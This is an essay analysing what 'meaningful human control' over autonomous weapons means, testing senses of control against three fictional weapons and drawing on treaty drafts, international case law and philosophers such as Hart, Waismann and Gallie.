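The first test is inconclusive for Case B, the loitering munition. The commander chose where the munition would search, but couldn't steer it or call it back. A listener can make sense of "The commander controlled the munition, but didn't control it" if the second "control" is stressed. This could be because "control" has two meanings, or because the listener understands that the commander had some control but not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can also make some sense of "that man is tall but he's not tall" if they have different standards of height in mind, although "tall" has only one meaning.

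The second test uses the sentence "The pilot controls the drone, and so does the air marshal," where the pilot flies the drone with a joystick and the air marshal decides which missions the squadron flies. Some people will picture an air marshal with a second joystick and hear a mild joke. Others will hear an ordinary remark about two people who have power over one aircraft. If everyone heard the joke, that would be evidence that "control" is ambiguous. But its absence would prove little, since ambiguous words don't reliably produce such jokes, as Viebahn argues in *Ambiguity and Zeugma* (2018).

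The second test also fails if one meaning includes the other. "Dog" can mean any dog or only a male. Suppose somebody sees a male, Harold sees a female, and the first person says "I saw a dog, and so did Harold." The wide meaning is enough to make the sentence true, so the sentence gives no evidence about the narrow one. "Control" may likewise have a wide meaning, influencing what a weapon does, and a narrow one, steering it. Everyone who steers a weapon also influences what it does, so the test can't separate the two.

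Denial is a better test for such pairs. "That isn't a dog, it's a bitch" makes sense, but "that isn't a lion, it's a lioness" does not, because "lion" has no separate meaning for males. "The commander didn't control the munition, but only planned its mission" also makes sense, but someone who used "control" only in the narrow way would say the same. The sentence is evidence of ambiguity only if the same speaker would at other times say that the commander controlled the munition by planning its mission.

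Linguists designed these tests to find several meanings in one person's language, so the tests can miss differences between the delegates in Geneva. Delegates can misunderstand each other even if each of them uses "control" with only one meaning, just as a British and an American diner can misunderstand each other about "biscuit".

The philosopher Saul Kripke suggested also checking whether other languages have separate words for the supposed meanings. German engineers use *Steuerung* for making a machine follow a preset program and *Regelung* for correcting it continuously through feedback, while English uses "control" for both. The commander in Case B has only *Steuerung*. This check is not conclusive, though, because Croatian has different words for a mother's brother and a father's brother, and "uncle" is still not ambiguous in English.

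The tests therefore don't show whether "control" is polysemous or just very general. Treaty drafters don't need to settle this, because they can list the main things delegates might mean by the word and check whether the same weapon would count as controlled under some of them but not others.

### Four familiar senses

In the first sense, a person controls a weapon by directing it as it acts, deciding on each attack shortly before the weapon carries it out. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, holds a view of this kind. He thinks a human operator must always take a "near-time decision" to initiate each attack, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) report in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

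In the second sense, a person controls a weapon by supervising it and being able to stop it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) defines meaningful human control in roughly this way, as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene in what it does. The operator need not start each attack, but must know enough about the situation and have enough time to decide whether to intervene.

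In the third sense, control means that people decide in advance where, when and against what a weapon may act, and the weapon stays within those limits. Engineers have a similar idea for self-driving cars, which a manufacturer may design only for certain roads and weather. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, extend this idea to a "moral operational design domain", which covers the situations where a system ought to operate as well as those where it can. A hammer can injure a person, but that use lies outside its moral domain.

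In the fourth sense, an armed force controls a weapon through its chain of command and the weapon's design. The people who build the weapon, test it, authorize it and plan its use all contribute, and none of them has to watch it. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, find this idea in American policy and call part of it "control-by-design". A 2012 Pentagon directive requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, realistic tests, and established training and doctrine, so that commanders can trust the weapon to work as they intend. Ekelhof's pilot, who bombs an unseen compound that others have studied and approved, belongs to an organisation with this kind of control.

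### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, propose a fifth sense, taken from the debate about free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in that debate that people are responsible for an action if the process by which they decided on it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose fear of open spaces stops them from helping a stranger in the street doesn't meet the first condition, since even a strong reason to go outside doesn't move them. A brainwashed person doesn't meet the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people decide and act, and adapt both conditions into necessary conditions of meaningful human control.

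The first condition is tracking. A system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software separate a person from the effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain this with Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which knowing something depends partly on what a person would believe if the facts were different. Suppose a commander doesn't want to hit a building with children inside. A targeting system tracks the presence of children if it would report them when they were there and wouldn't when they weren't. It also has to act on the commander's reason by holding fire when it detects them.

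A good record so far doesn't prove that a system tracks the right thing. In one experiment, software learned to sort photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies correctly, but it did so by relying on the background, because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon could pass every test on a range and still respond to some feature unrelated to the reasons for an attack.

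Tracing is the second condition. Among the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system, there must be at least one who:

1. understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
2. understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally because of those effects and their own role.

The name comes from cases like that of a drunk driver who can't react in time to avoid an accident but is still responsible for it, because the accident traces back to the choice to drink.

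The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its weaknesses well but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but, for lack of training, overestimate the weapon. Nobody intends to misuse it, and together the programmers and commanders have all the required understanding. But no single person understands both the weapon and their own responsibility for its use, so on this account the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

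Neither condition requires anybody to be present at the attack or able to stop it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that engineers usually think of control as a causal relation between an operator and a machine, whereas on the tracking account it depends on how well the machine's behavior follows people's reasons. The two ideas can conflict. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) describes an arrow that steers itself back onto the path its archer chose, and says that it follows human intent but is not controlled by a human. On the tracking account, however, following human intent in the right way is a large part of control.

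Devitt also imagines that a child walks into a targeted building after launch and the projectile aborts its mission without asking anyone. Someone who thinks of control as directing would say that the machine made the decisive choice. But the projectile tracks the commander's reasons better than an ordinary missile, which would have hit the building. More autonomy can therefore mean less control in the sense of directing and more in the sense of tracking reasons.

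### Verdicts on the three cases

The table applies the five senses to the three fictional cases, assuming that the armed forces have tested their systems and trained the people who use them. "Yes" in the last row means only that a case meets both conditions, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't claim the conditions are sufficient.

| Sense of "control" | Case A: missile defence | Case B: loitering munition | Case C: target software |
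|---|---|---|---|
| Directing each attack | No | No | Yes |
| Supervising with a power to stop | For the system, but not for each shot | No | Doubtful |
| Limiting the effects | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chain of command and design | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tracking and tracing | Probably yes | No, if civilians may be near the radar | Probably no |

In Case A, the officer could switch off the system beforehand but could not stop a particular shot. Whether this counts as supervision depends on whether the officer has to supervise the system or the shot. The officer's check for friendly and civilian aircraft helps with tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that people can improve control by arranging the surroundings so that hard choices don't arise, for instance by giving self-driving cars a lane without pedestrians.

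The commander in Case B set an area, a duration and a type of target, as the third sense requires. But the munition would attack a matching radar even with a bus parked next to it. If the commander's reasons include sparing the people on the bus, the munition doesn't track those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can have meaningful control over it, because the weapon does what that commander wants. Oddly, a ruthless commander could then control the munition while a decent one who launched it would not. To avoid this, one could count only the reasons that the law recognizes. The account allows this because it refers to "relevant" reasons, but people who disagree about which reasons are relevant will also disagree about who has control.

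Case C passes the first test because the analyst decides on each strike, but a few seconds may be too little time for supervision. Nothing in the case limits which people the software may nominate, or how many. Tracking probably fails too, because an analyst who approves nearly everything would be unlikely to notice if the software scored people on an irrelevant feature.

The first and third rows have opposite results for Cases B and C. A rule that requires people to direct attacks permits the software and forbids the munition, and a rule that requires them to limit effects does the reverse. This could not happen if "control" had a single scale and the delegates disagreed only about how much was enough, because every weapon that met a strict standard would also meet a looser one. Directing and limiting therefore need more than one scale. Holland Michel's article left open whether a hand on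 the trigger and control shared with an engineer are two ideas or two ends of one scale.

The fourth row has a different problem, because all three cases pass. Any well-organised armed force would have control in this sense over almost any weapon it had properly tested. That may be a reason to supplement this sense, but it doesn't show that people who use the word this way are misusing it. It is normal English to say that a general controls an army, even though the general doesn't aim the rifles.

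### What "meaningful" adds

"Meaningful" also has several possible senses. It may mean significant, so that a person determines much of what happens. It may mean effective, so that what the person does works. Or it may mean morally adequate, so that the person has the kind of control that makes it fair to hold them responsible.

A person can have one of these kinds of control without having another. Suppose that the analyst in Case C spends ten minutes on a nomination and approves it because the screen shows a forged image. The analyst's control was significant, since there would have been no strike without the approval, and it was effective, since the order was carried out. But it would be unfair to blame the analyst for the deaths, so the control may not have been morally adequate. An operator who can only use a reliable abort switch has effective control over aborting the attack, but perhaps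 not significant control over the attack itself.

Much of the academic literature uses "control" in the second or third sense. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes a widely shared view that "mere" control is not enough, because a person in the loop may be unable to keep up with the machine. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* similarly describes a demand for more genuine control than an operator who lacks time and information can provide.

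The United States has used the phrase differently. In a statement to the experts' group, quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, its delegation said that an operator might exercise "meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon system" and still exercise little or no judgment, by reflexively pressing a button to approve the strikes that the system recommends. In their 2016 briefing paper, Moyes and Roff had described almost the same operator as having no control in any substantive sense. Both considered the behavior inadequate, but only the US delegation counted it as meaningful control. This difference is some of the clearest evidence that the phrase itself is ambiguous, and it helps explain why delegations have argued over the order of the words in "human judgement and control".

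### From control to command

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They argue that control conflicts with autonomy, since armies gain little from a machine that acts by itself if a person has to oversee everything it does. Control by radio may also fail when an enemy jams the signal. Australian military doctrine already separates the two words. Command covers responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability, while control is narrower and concerns carrying out orders. Hepworth and colleagues would give machines the subordinate's role in mission command, an approach in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and subordinates decide how to achieve that purpose.

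They illustrate this with a fictional story about an unarmed self-driving vehicle. A soldier is badly wounded, and the commander orders the vehicle to take the soldier to a field hospital by a partly hidden track. If a change of route adds more than 5 percent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message, but there is no radio connection, so it takes the detour without a reply. The commander approves the detour when the message finally arrives, and the soldier reaches surgery.

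Human control in the sense of supervision lapsed when the radio failed, but control in the sense of command continued because the vehicle was still pursuing the commander's purpose. The proposal therefore replaces the old requirement with a different one, as Hepworth and colleagues openly say. Their choice of a rescue as the example makes the change look attractive. If the vehicle were a munition and the 5 percent a limit on the area it may search, the same initiative would take it into places the commander had not allowed. Someone who understands control as limiting a weapon's effects would count that as a loss of control, even if the commander approved it afterwards.

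It is also unclear how much of mission command can apply to a machine. Hepworth and colleagues list six central principles and report that risk acceptance applies to machines, mutual trust does not, and the other four (shared understanding, the commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative) apply only in part. The new phrase also already has more than one sense. Devitt introduced it to this debate in 2023 for a scheme in which people approve bounded actions in advance for a range of scenarios, much as patients write instructions for their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues use it for delegation within a commander's intent.

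### Effective control and overall control

International lawyers have argued about the meaning of "control" before, in cases about armed groups. During the 1980s the United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, who were fighting the government of Nicaragua. Nicaragua took the United States to the International Court of Justice. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities* (1986), the Court held that the contras' violations of humanitarian law would count as acts of the United States only if the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations took place. General control over a force that depended heavily on American support was not enough, and the Court did not attribute the violations to the United States.

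The same judgment also uses "control" for a state's power over its own territory. The Court quoted an earlier ruling that this control does not by itself prove that the state knew about unlawful acts there. Lawyers have no trouble with this second use, because the context shows what is being controlled.

The other test comes from the United Nations tribunal that tried people for crimes committed in the wars in the former Yugoslavia. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, faced some charges that applied only if the conflict was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb forces were acting for the government in Belgrade. The appeal judges said that "some measure of control" was necessary, and then that it was "imperative to specify" how much, according to IRMCT's *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, an entry in the official database of the tribunal's case law.

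The ICTY's appeal judges (1999) rejected effective control as a general test. They reasoned that the law attributes private acts to states so that states can't escape responsibility by getting private individuals to do what officials should not do. They thought a test that always required specific instructions would make escape too easy. For organised armed groups, the judges required only "overall control". A state has this if it pays or equips a group and also helps to plan or coordinate its military activities, even if it doesn't order any particular operation.

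Overall control is easier to prove than effective control, but the two tests also differ in what the state has to control, which is the group for overall control and the particular operation for effective control. A government that planned a militia's whole campaign could have a great deal of overall control without having effective control of a massacre that the militia committed on its own initiative.

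The International Court of Justice replied in 2007, in a case that Bosnia had brought against Serbia over the genocide at Srebrenica. The Court applied the effective control test and found that the killings by Bosnian Serb forces were not attributable to Serbia (Cassese, 2007, *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*). Cassese had been one of the judges in Tadić's appeal. The Court said that overall control might well be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international, but that it stretched the responsibility of states too far. The judges in Tadić's case had thought that both questions logically needed the same test, but the Court disagreed because the questions were different.

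By then the labels were clear, and lawyers could explain how the tests differed and predict when they would give different results. But they did not settle which test should govern a state's responsibility, and the two courts supported their answers with arguments about what that branch of law is for.

The precedent applies only partly to weapons, because a loose test of control would have the opposite effect there. In the court cases, a state that had control was responsible for what the group did, so a loose test made more states responsible. Under a treaty on autonomous weapons, a state that has control may use the weapon, so a loose test would permit more weapons. Someone whose main concern is to protect civilians could therefore consistently support the looser test in Tadić's case and a stricter one in the Geneva talks.

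### Choosing the sense

Drafters can remove this kind of ambiguity completely. If a treaty requires a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens, State Z can't accept the text and claim that its programmers have already complied. The drafters can make this requirement the definition of "control" or leave the word out. They can also combine senses. A treaty that required both limits on a weapon's effects and a power to stop it would forbid Case B, because nobody can recall the munition, and Case C, because nobody has limited the nominations. It would permit Case A if being able to switch off the system between attacks counted as a power to stop it, which the text could specify.

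Some vagueness would remain, since "shortly before" has borderline cases. But delegates who argued about whether a decision two hours before an attack was close enough would mean the same thing by "control".

Choosing a sense is the harder task, because the choice depends on what the rule is for, and neither a dictionary nor a linguist's test can settle that. If the aim is to prevent machines from deciding whom to kill, a person has to direct each attack. If it is to protect civilians from weapons that roam too widely, limits on area, time and targets may protect them better. If it is to make sure somebody is answerable afterwards, the tracing condition is closer to what states need. State X and State Z could agree about what each of the five definitions permits and still vote for different ones.

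## Open texture: cases the drafters did not foresee

Suppose States X and Z do agree on one definition of "control", and it gives a clear answer in Cases A, B and C. The problem of open texture remains, because an engineer may later build a weapon that the delegates never imagined, and the definition may not settle whether anyone controls it.

### Gold that gives off a new radiation

Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in "Verifiability" (1945). Some philosophers at the time thought that a statement about a physical object was equivalent to a collection of statements about what people see and feel, so enough observations could prove it conclusively. Waismann replied that no such collection is ever complete (Bix 1991, *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*).

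One of Waismann's examples is a substance that reacts chemically just like gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. Chemists can tell gold from silver and platinum, but nothing in their use of the word "gold" settles whether it applies to this substance. They could decide that it doesn't and add the absence of that radiation to the definition, but the next sample might differ from ordinary gold in some other way. Waismann thought that this process would never end.

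Chemists agree about which of the samples they meet are gold, so "gold" is not vague in the way that "heap" is. Waismann therefore described open texture as the possibility of vagueness. He thought that more accurate rules can remove vagueness but not open texture, because people write rules only for doubts that have occurred to them. He didn't consider this a fault. He thought that a concept is good if it serves its purpose, and that the demand for absolute precision is utopian.

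A more recent article, *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann did not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The distinction matters in practice because an official who can't classify a new weapon may just need another test result. The problem is open texture only if the official has all the facts and still needs a decision about what the word covers.

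Anthony Quinton, who wrote the introduction to a volume of Waismann's papers, explained how the gaps arise. People apply a word by a few criteria. When something meets those criteria, certain other conditions normally hold too, but nobody bothers to mention them. If something meets the criteria without those conditions, speakers have no settled way to describe it.

### Vehicles in the park

The best-known legal example comes from a 1958 debate between Hart and Lon Fuller, which Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, calls a landmark of modern jurisprudence. In the example, a rule forbids taking a vehicle into the park. Hart held that such a rule has a core of clear cases, such as an ordinary car, and a penumbra of uncertain ones, such as a bicycle or roller skates.

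Hart later gave two reasons why lawmakers can't remove the penumbra, in "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He called them ignorance of fact and indeterminacy of aim. Lawmakers don't know every combination of circumstances that the future will bring, so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't think of. When they banned cars, they chose peace and quiet over the convenience of drivers, but they didn't choose between peace and quiet and the pleasure of a child with an electric toy car. An official who meets the child has to make that choice for them.

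Lawmakers could try to prevent this by fixing the meaning of "vehicle" in advance, for example as anything with wheels and a motor. Hart thought they would then be settling future cases "in the dark". That definition would clearly make an electric wheelchair a vehicle, a result hardly anyone would want.

Fuller replied with an example from the core. Some citizens want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is far from clear that the rule forbids the memorial. Fuller concluded that the words of a rule never decide a case by themselves, and that a judge always has to ask what the rule is for.

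The truck example shows that people may want an exception to a clearly worded rule, but not that the wording is unclear. Schauer's *On the Open Texture of Law* (2011) distinguishes these two issues. Legal language has open texture because all language does, but whether judges may set aside a clear rule in an unforeseen case depends on the legal system.

Hart's version also differs from Waismann's in how strange the new case has to be. Waismann wrote of a cat that grows to a gigantic size, whereas Hart's lawmakers could have thought of roller skates if they had spent another hour on the rule. Bix suggests that if a very careful drafter listed dozens of things that might turn up in a park and wrote a clause for each, the remaining surprises would start to resemble Waismann's. Bix also reads Hart as arguing more about policy than about language. On this reading, officials could apply rules mechanically,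 but the results would be bad, so they should have some discretion.

### A definition meets three new weapons

Control over a weapon could be defined this way: "A weapon is under human control if a trained person knows how it behaves, has set the type of target, the area and the period in which it may attack, and has authorised it to attack within those limits." This is a version of control as limiting a weapon's effects. Under this definition, the officer in Case A and the commander in Case B, the two cases that involve autonomous weapons, clearly have control. State X's delegates would understand the definition but vote against it.

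Suppose the army in Case B buys a reusable version of its munition. If it finds no target, it flies home and its software retrains on the signals it recorded. An officer tests and approves it in March. By June, after forty flights, it also accepts signals that only resemble the stored radar signature, including one from a harbour radar that guides ferries. A commander who knows how the munition behaved in March then launches it with the same target type, area and period as before. One lawyer might say that the target type is still "air-defence radar" and that the software is making mistakes. Another might say that the software has changed the target type and that no person set the new one.

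A swarm raises a different doubt about whether a person set the area in which "it" may attack, because "it" could be one munition or the whole swarm. Suppose the commander sends twelve munitions to search the same 300 square kilometres and assigns 25 square kilometres to each. The enemy shoots down three, and the other nine divide the whole area among themselves again. No munition leaves the 300 square kilometres, but each now searches ground that the commander had given to another. The same doubt applies to the period. If fresh munitions keep replacing those that run out of fuel, the swarm can search for six hours although no munition flies for more than ninety minutes.

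In the third example, drones, a coastal radar, a ship and several launchers share data over a network. Whichever computer has the best connection selects a target and passes it to the nearest launcher. The ship's computer selects the targets on Monday, but on Tuesday the enemy jams the ship and a computer in a truck takes over. The commander has set limits for the launchers, but the definition applies to "a weapon", and no single object in this network both selects and strikes a target.

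Quinton's explanation fits all three examples. In Cases A and B, the software in use was the version somebody had tested, each weapon had one area, and the machine that selected a target also attacked it or controlled the missile that did. The definition depended on these conditions without mentioning them.

These weapons are much less far-fetched than a giant cat, and diplomats have considered some of them. Under the experts' draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, states should ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning in real time. Yet the munition that came to accept the ferry radar may have complied with that clause, because the type of target, the area and the period stayed the same on paper and the software learned between missions.

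### "Operating together"

On 4 September 2026 the experts' group adopted a report by consensus. Its paragraph 25 characterises lethal autonomous weapon systems. Aurel Sari examined the wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!. The paragraph covers weapons and other technology "operating together" if the combination can find, choose and attack a target with deadly results without a human operator intervening.

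For many weapons, this gives a clear answer. On the last day of the talks, according to the United Nations transcript, the group's chair recorded how delegations understood the paragraph. If the people planning an attack pick out a particular enemy formation, they have determined a specific group of targets themselves. If they name only a category, and the system determines which objects in it to attack, the system remains within the characterisation. The munition in Case B is an autonomous weapon because the commander named a type of radar and the munition found one.

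Networks are a harder case. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". Sari takes this to mean that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. On this reading, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. Some delegations disliked the term, and on 31 August the chair replaced it with "operate together". According to the UN transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he told the meeting that the new phrase had the same meaning and avoided words that delegations might understand differently.

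Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. Engineers normally design a launcher and its missile for each other, but sensors, computers and weapons in a network can work together much more loosely. The component that finds a possible target, the one that confirms it and the one that attacks may all change with the circumstances. The combination that counts as the autonomous weapon system then changes too, and it may be impossible to know in advance.

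The word "capable" adds to the difficulty. The chair confirmed that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. Sari argues that, read literally, it might then include individual sensors and computers just because they could contribute to selecting a target. The software in Case C only advises an analyst, but the army could connect it to a munition. Australia's delegate said that the text was not meant to cover software that only supplies information to an autonomous weapon, but the phrase "operating together" doesn't clearly exclude such software.

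This uncertainty also affects what control requires. If a surveillance drone counts as part of the weapon system whenever it supplies data, somebody may need to understand and limit what the drone does. If it doesn't, the commander may have full control over the system without knowing how the drone selects what to report.

The example fits Hart's account better than Waismann's. The delegates knew that armies already connect sensors to weapons, though they couldn't know which combinations armies will build in ten years, so ignorance of fact explains only part of the problem. They also had not decided whether they wanted to regulate the sensors, which is indeterminacy of aim, and they chose words they could accept without deciding. The paragraph can still be useful for simpler weapons. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written shortly before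 the chair changed the wording, called the characterisation "workable and principled". Ireland's delegate told the August meeting that trying to agree on a watertight version before negotiations was futile, and wondered whether the right language existed.

### A defect that nearly every term shares

*Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) reports that Waismann thought most, but not all, empirical concepts have open texture. The vocabulary of war has it too. Additional Protocol I of 1977, one of the main treaties of humanitarian law, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. Governments now disagree about whether a cyber operation that only deletes data is an attack, but few would conclude that the law should stop using the word.

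Open texture is not a special reason to reject "meaningful human control". Anyone who rejected the term for that reason would also have to reject rival phrases such as "appropriate human judgment" and most existing law.

In one respect the bare phrase is easier to apply to a new weapon than a definition is. A lawyer who has only the phrase can ask whether people keep enough control over the swarm, which is hard to answer but makes sense, while a lawyer who has the definition must first work out what "it" refers to. An exact definition mentions more features than a general phrase does, so a new weapon is more likely to have some of them but not others. Hart makes a related point about the duty of drivers and others to take reasonable care. A rule that everyone must stop, look and listen would work badly in some cases, because looking is sometimes useless and stopping could be fatal if a passenger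 is bleeding to death. Lawmakers do better to require reasonable care and let courts work out what it involves. The disadvantage is that people may learn what the standard required only after they have broken it.

Someone might reply that open texture matters more here because the technology changes so quickly. Hart wrote that people can foresee future cases better in some fields than in others. The Government of the Netherlands' briefing on the experts' group, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, states that the talks began with autonomous weapons as a future concern, and that the weapons have since developed ever more rapidly. The group started work in 2017. At the August meeting, Bangladesh's delegate warned that further delay could let technology overtake what states had agreed. If a new kind of weapon appears every year, a definition will meet many unforeseen cases before anyone revises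 it.

The reply is partly right, but much of this change does not create open texture. A munition that flies twice as far as the last one raises the familiar question of how large a search area is too large. Drafters can prepare for new technology by describing what a weapon does, not how it works, and Bulgaria and Nigeria praised paragraph 25 for doing this. A munition with a sensor that nobody has invented yet would still identify, select and engage targets. This approach fails when engineers find a new way to divide the tasks among machines, as they do in a network. Rapid change is therefore a good reason to revise definitions often, but it would be as much of a problem for any other phrase.

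### Adding clauses

The drafters of the definition could add three clauses. The first would deal with the munition by barring anyone from using software that has changed since its approval. The second would deal with the swarm by applying limits on area and time to it as a whole. The third would deal with the network by counting every component that helps to select a target as part of the weapon.

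New doubts would follow. Technicians may load an updated list of enemy radar signatures every morning, and lawyers could argue about whether the software has changed. Two allied swarms may merge in flight. A satellite company may sell images without knowing that a computer uses them to select targets. Drafters can add clauses for all of these cases, but those clauses will also use general words, and new cases will arise that the words don't clearly cover.

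Extra clauses also have the drawback that Hart described. The ban on changed software would prevent the army from using the version that had learned to attack ferry radars. But the army would also have to wait for approval before using a version corrected to ignore those radars.

Drafters can reduce surprises by testing their wording on imagined cases. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis*, which the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research published in June 2026 for this kind of work, describes realistic situations in which armed forces could use autonomous weapons. The Geneva delegates did something similar when they discussed weapons that lie dormant for a long time after somebody has chosen their targets. Ireland's delegate pointed out that the operator's assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates, and the chair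 proposed adding a reference to the moment of engagement. Drafters can use such exercises to find cases they had overlooked, but not to anticipate weapons that nobody can imagine.

### Reviews, conferences and purposes

No text can settle everything in advance, so institutions have to deal with new cases as they arise. One way is to examine each new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Unlike the treaty's drafters, the reviewers can test the actual munition and read its software.

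But a reviewer first has to know what the weapon is. Sari points out that on a wide reading of "capable", states might have to review equipment that is not itself a weapon or means of warfare, and that it is unclear whether the delegates intended this. A review also provides little information about software that retrains itself afterwards. Under the December 2025 draft, states should review later modifications that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon selects targets. But several changes that each look insignificant might together cause the weapon to select a new type of target.

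States also review their own weapons, usually in private, and the draft only encouraged them to share their practices voluntarily. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey, one of the states that are not parties to Protocol I, told the final session that each state would conduct reviews in accordance with its own obligations.

Another way is to change the text. The parties to the CCW hold a review conference about every five years, where they can fill gaps. In 2001, for example, they agreed to extend the treaty to conflicts within a single state. Paragraph 25 explicitly allows for later changes to the characterisation. Cameroon's delegate valued this provision because the technology could alter the nature and degree of autonomy.

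The weakness of this method is that every party can block a change. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that, at the conference in November 2026, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". If the parties need years to agree on how to begin, they are unlikely to keep up with changes in software.

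Hart describes a quicker method from domestic law, in which a legislature requires an industry to provide safe systems of work and leaves the detailed rules to a specialised agency. States could likewise authorise a technical committee to decide how a treaty applies to swarms. They would have to give up some of their own authority to interpret the treaty, and at least one major military power seems unwilling to do so. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate said that states should decide the specific forms and methods of human control for themselves, according to the UN transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

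The remaining option is interpretation. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must read a treaty's words in their context and in the light of its object and purpose, which is close to what Fuller recommended. Suppose that the limits on area and time exist to keep a commander's information about civilians up to date. If the commander has checked all 300 square kilometres, any munition can search any part of the area without defeating that purpose. But a six-hour search by the swarm can defeat it, because the information gets older even if fresh munitions keep arriving. Someone who knows the purpose can therefore apply the limits to the swarm, even though the drafters never mentioned swarms.

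The method fails when a rule has several purposes that conflict in the new case. If the network hits fewer civilians than human planners do, a lawyer who thinks the rule exists to protect civilians has a reason to permit it, but one who thinks the rule exists so that a person decides whom to kill has a reason to forbid it. The drafters may never have chosen between these purposes, because the two didn't conflict when the rule was applied to older weapons.

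States also disagree openly about what the text is meant to achieve. Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no standards beyond existing humanitarian law, while Austria wanted a treaty to distinguish acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones.

Bix notes that Hart writes as if a single "we" first made a rule and then decided the cases it had left open. Most legal systems separate these roles, and Bix finds discretion less troubling when the same people hold both. That would often happen under a treaty on autonomous weapons, since a government that helped write the treaty would usually be the first to interpret it for its own forces. But it would do so after paying for the weapon, and the other governments that wrote the treaty might never learn what it had decided.

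## Disagreement about values: is it an essentially contested concept?

Turkey and Austria want different things from a rule on human control. A clearer definition would not reconcile them, because each government would judge the definition by its own purposes. Some philosophers think certain concepts permanently attract such disputes, and call these concepts essentially contested.

### Champions without a scoreboard

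The idea comes from the British philosopher W. B. Gallie. His paper *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) imagines a championship in a game something like skittles. One team bowls as fast as it can, another concentrates on direction, and others rely on height, swerve or spin. Nobody keeps score, there are no judges, and the season never ends. The champions are whichever team plays best. Each team's supporters sincerely believe that their own team does, so they call it the champions and try to convert other teams' supporters.

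Gallie thought that people argue about art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life in much the same way. He set out seven conditions:

1. The concept is appraisive, which means that people use it to give credit for something they value.
2. The valued thing is complex. It has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can describe it in various ways, ranking its parts in different orders of importance without absurdity.
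4. The concept is open, so what deserves the credit may change with circumstances that nobody can predict.
5. People use it both aggressively and defensively. Each party knows that others dispute its use and has some grasp of their criteria.
6. All the rival uses derive from an original exemplar, such as an admired earlier team, whose authority every party accepts.
7. It is plausible that continued competition between the parties sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as possible.

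The first five conditions define an essentially contested concept. Gallie added two more conditions, the exemplar and the benefit from competition, to exclude muddles, in which people use one word for two different things and would stop arguing if they noticed. For example, a football supporter and a cricket supporter who both say "we are the champions" have nothing to argue about, because they are talking about different sports.

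An essentially contested concept can also be ambiguous and vague. Gallie noted that a concept people describe in several ways is liable to be ambiguous at first, and that an open concept is persistently vague because one proper use of it does not reliably show what the next will be.

### The conditions that the term mostly meets

"Meaningful human control" is appraisive in nearly all its uses, because an army that claims to have it is claiming credit. The exception is the American use of the phrase for an operator who reflexively presses a button, which implies no credit.

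The control is also complex. Enemark's *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to a House of Lords committee, lists five signs that control is meaningful: it covers the critical functions of selecting and engaging targets; people can exercise it in time; they don't trust the machine too much; somebody can fairly be blamed for wrongdoing; and the control is built into the weapon's design, so that nobody can hand it over to the machine by flicking a switch.

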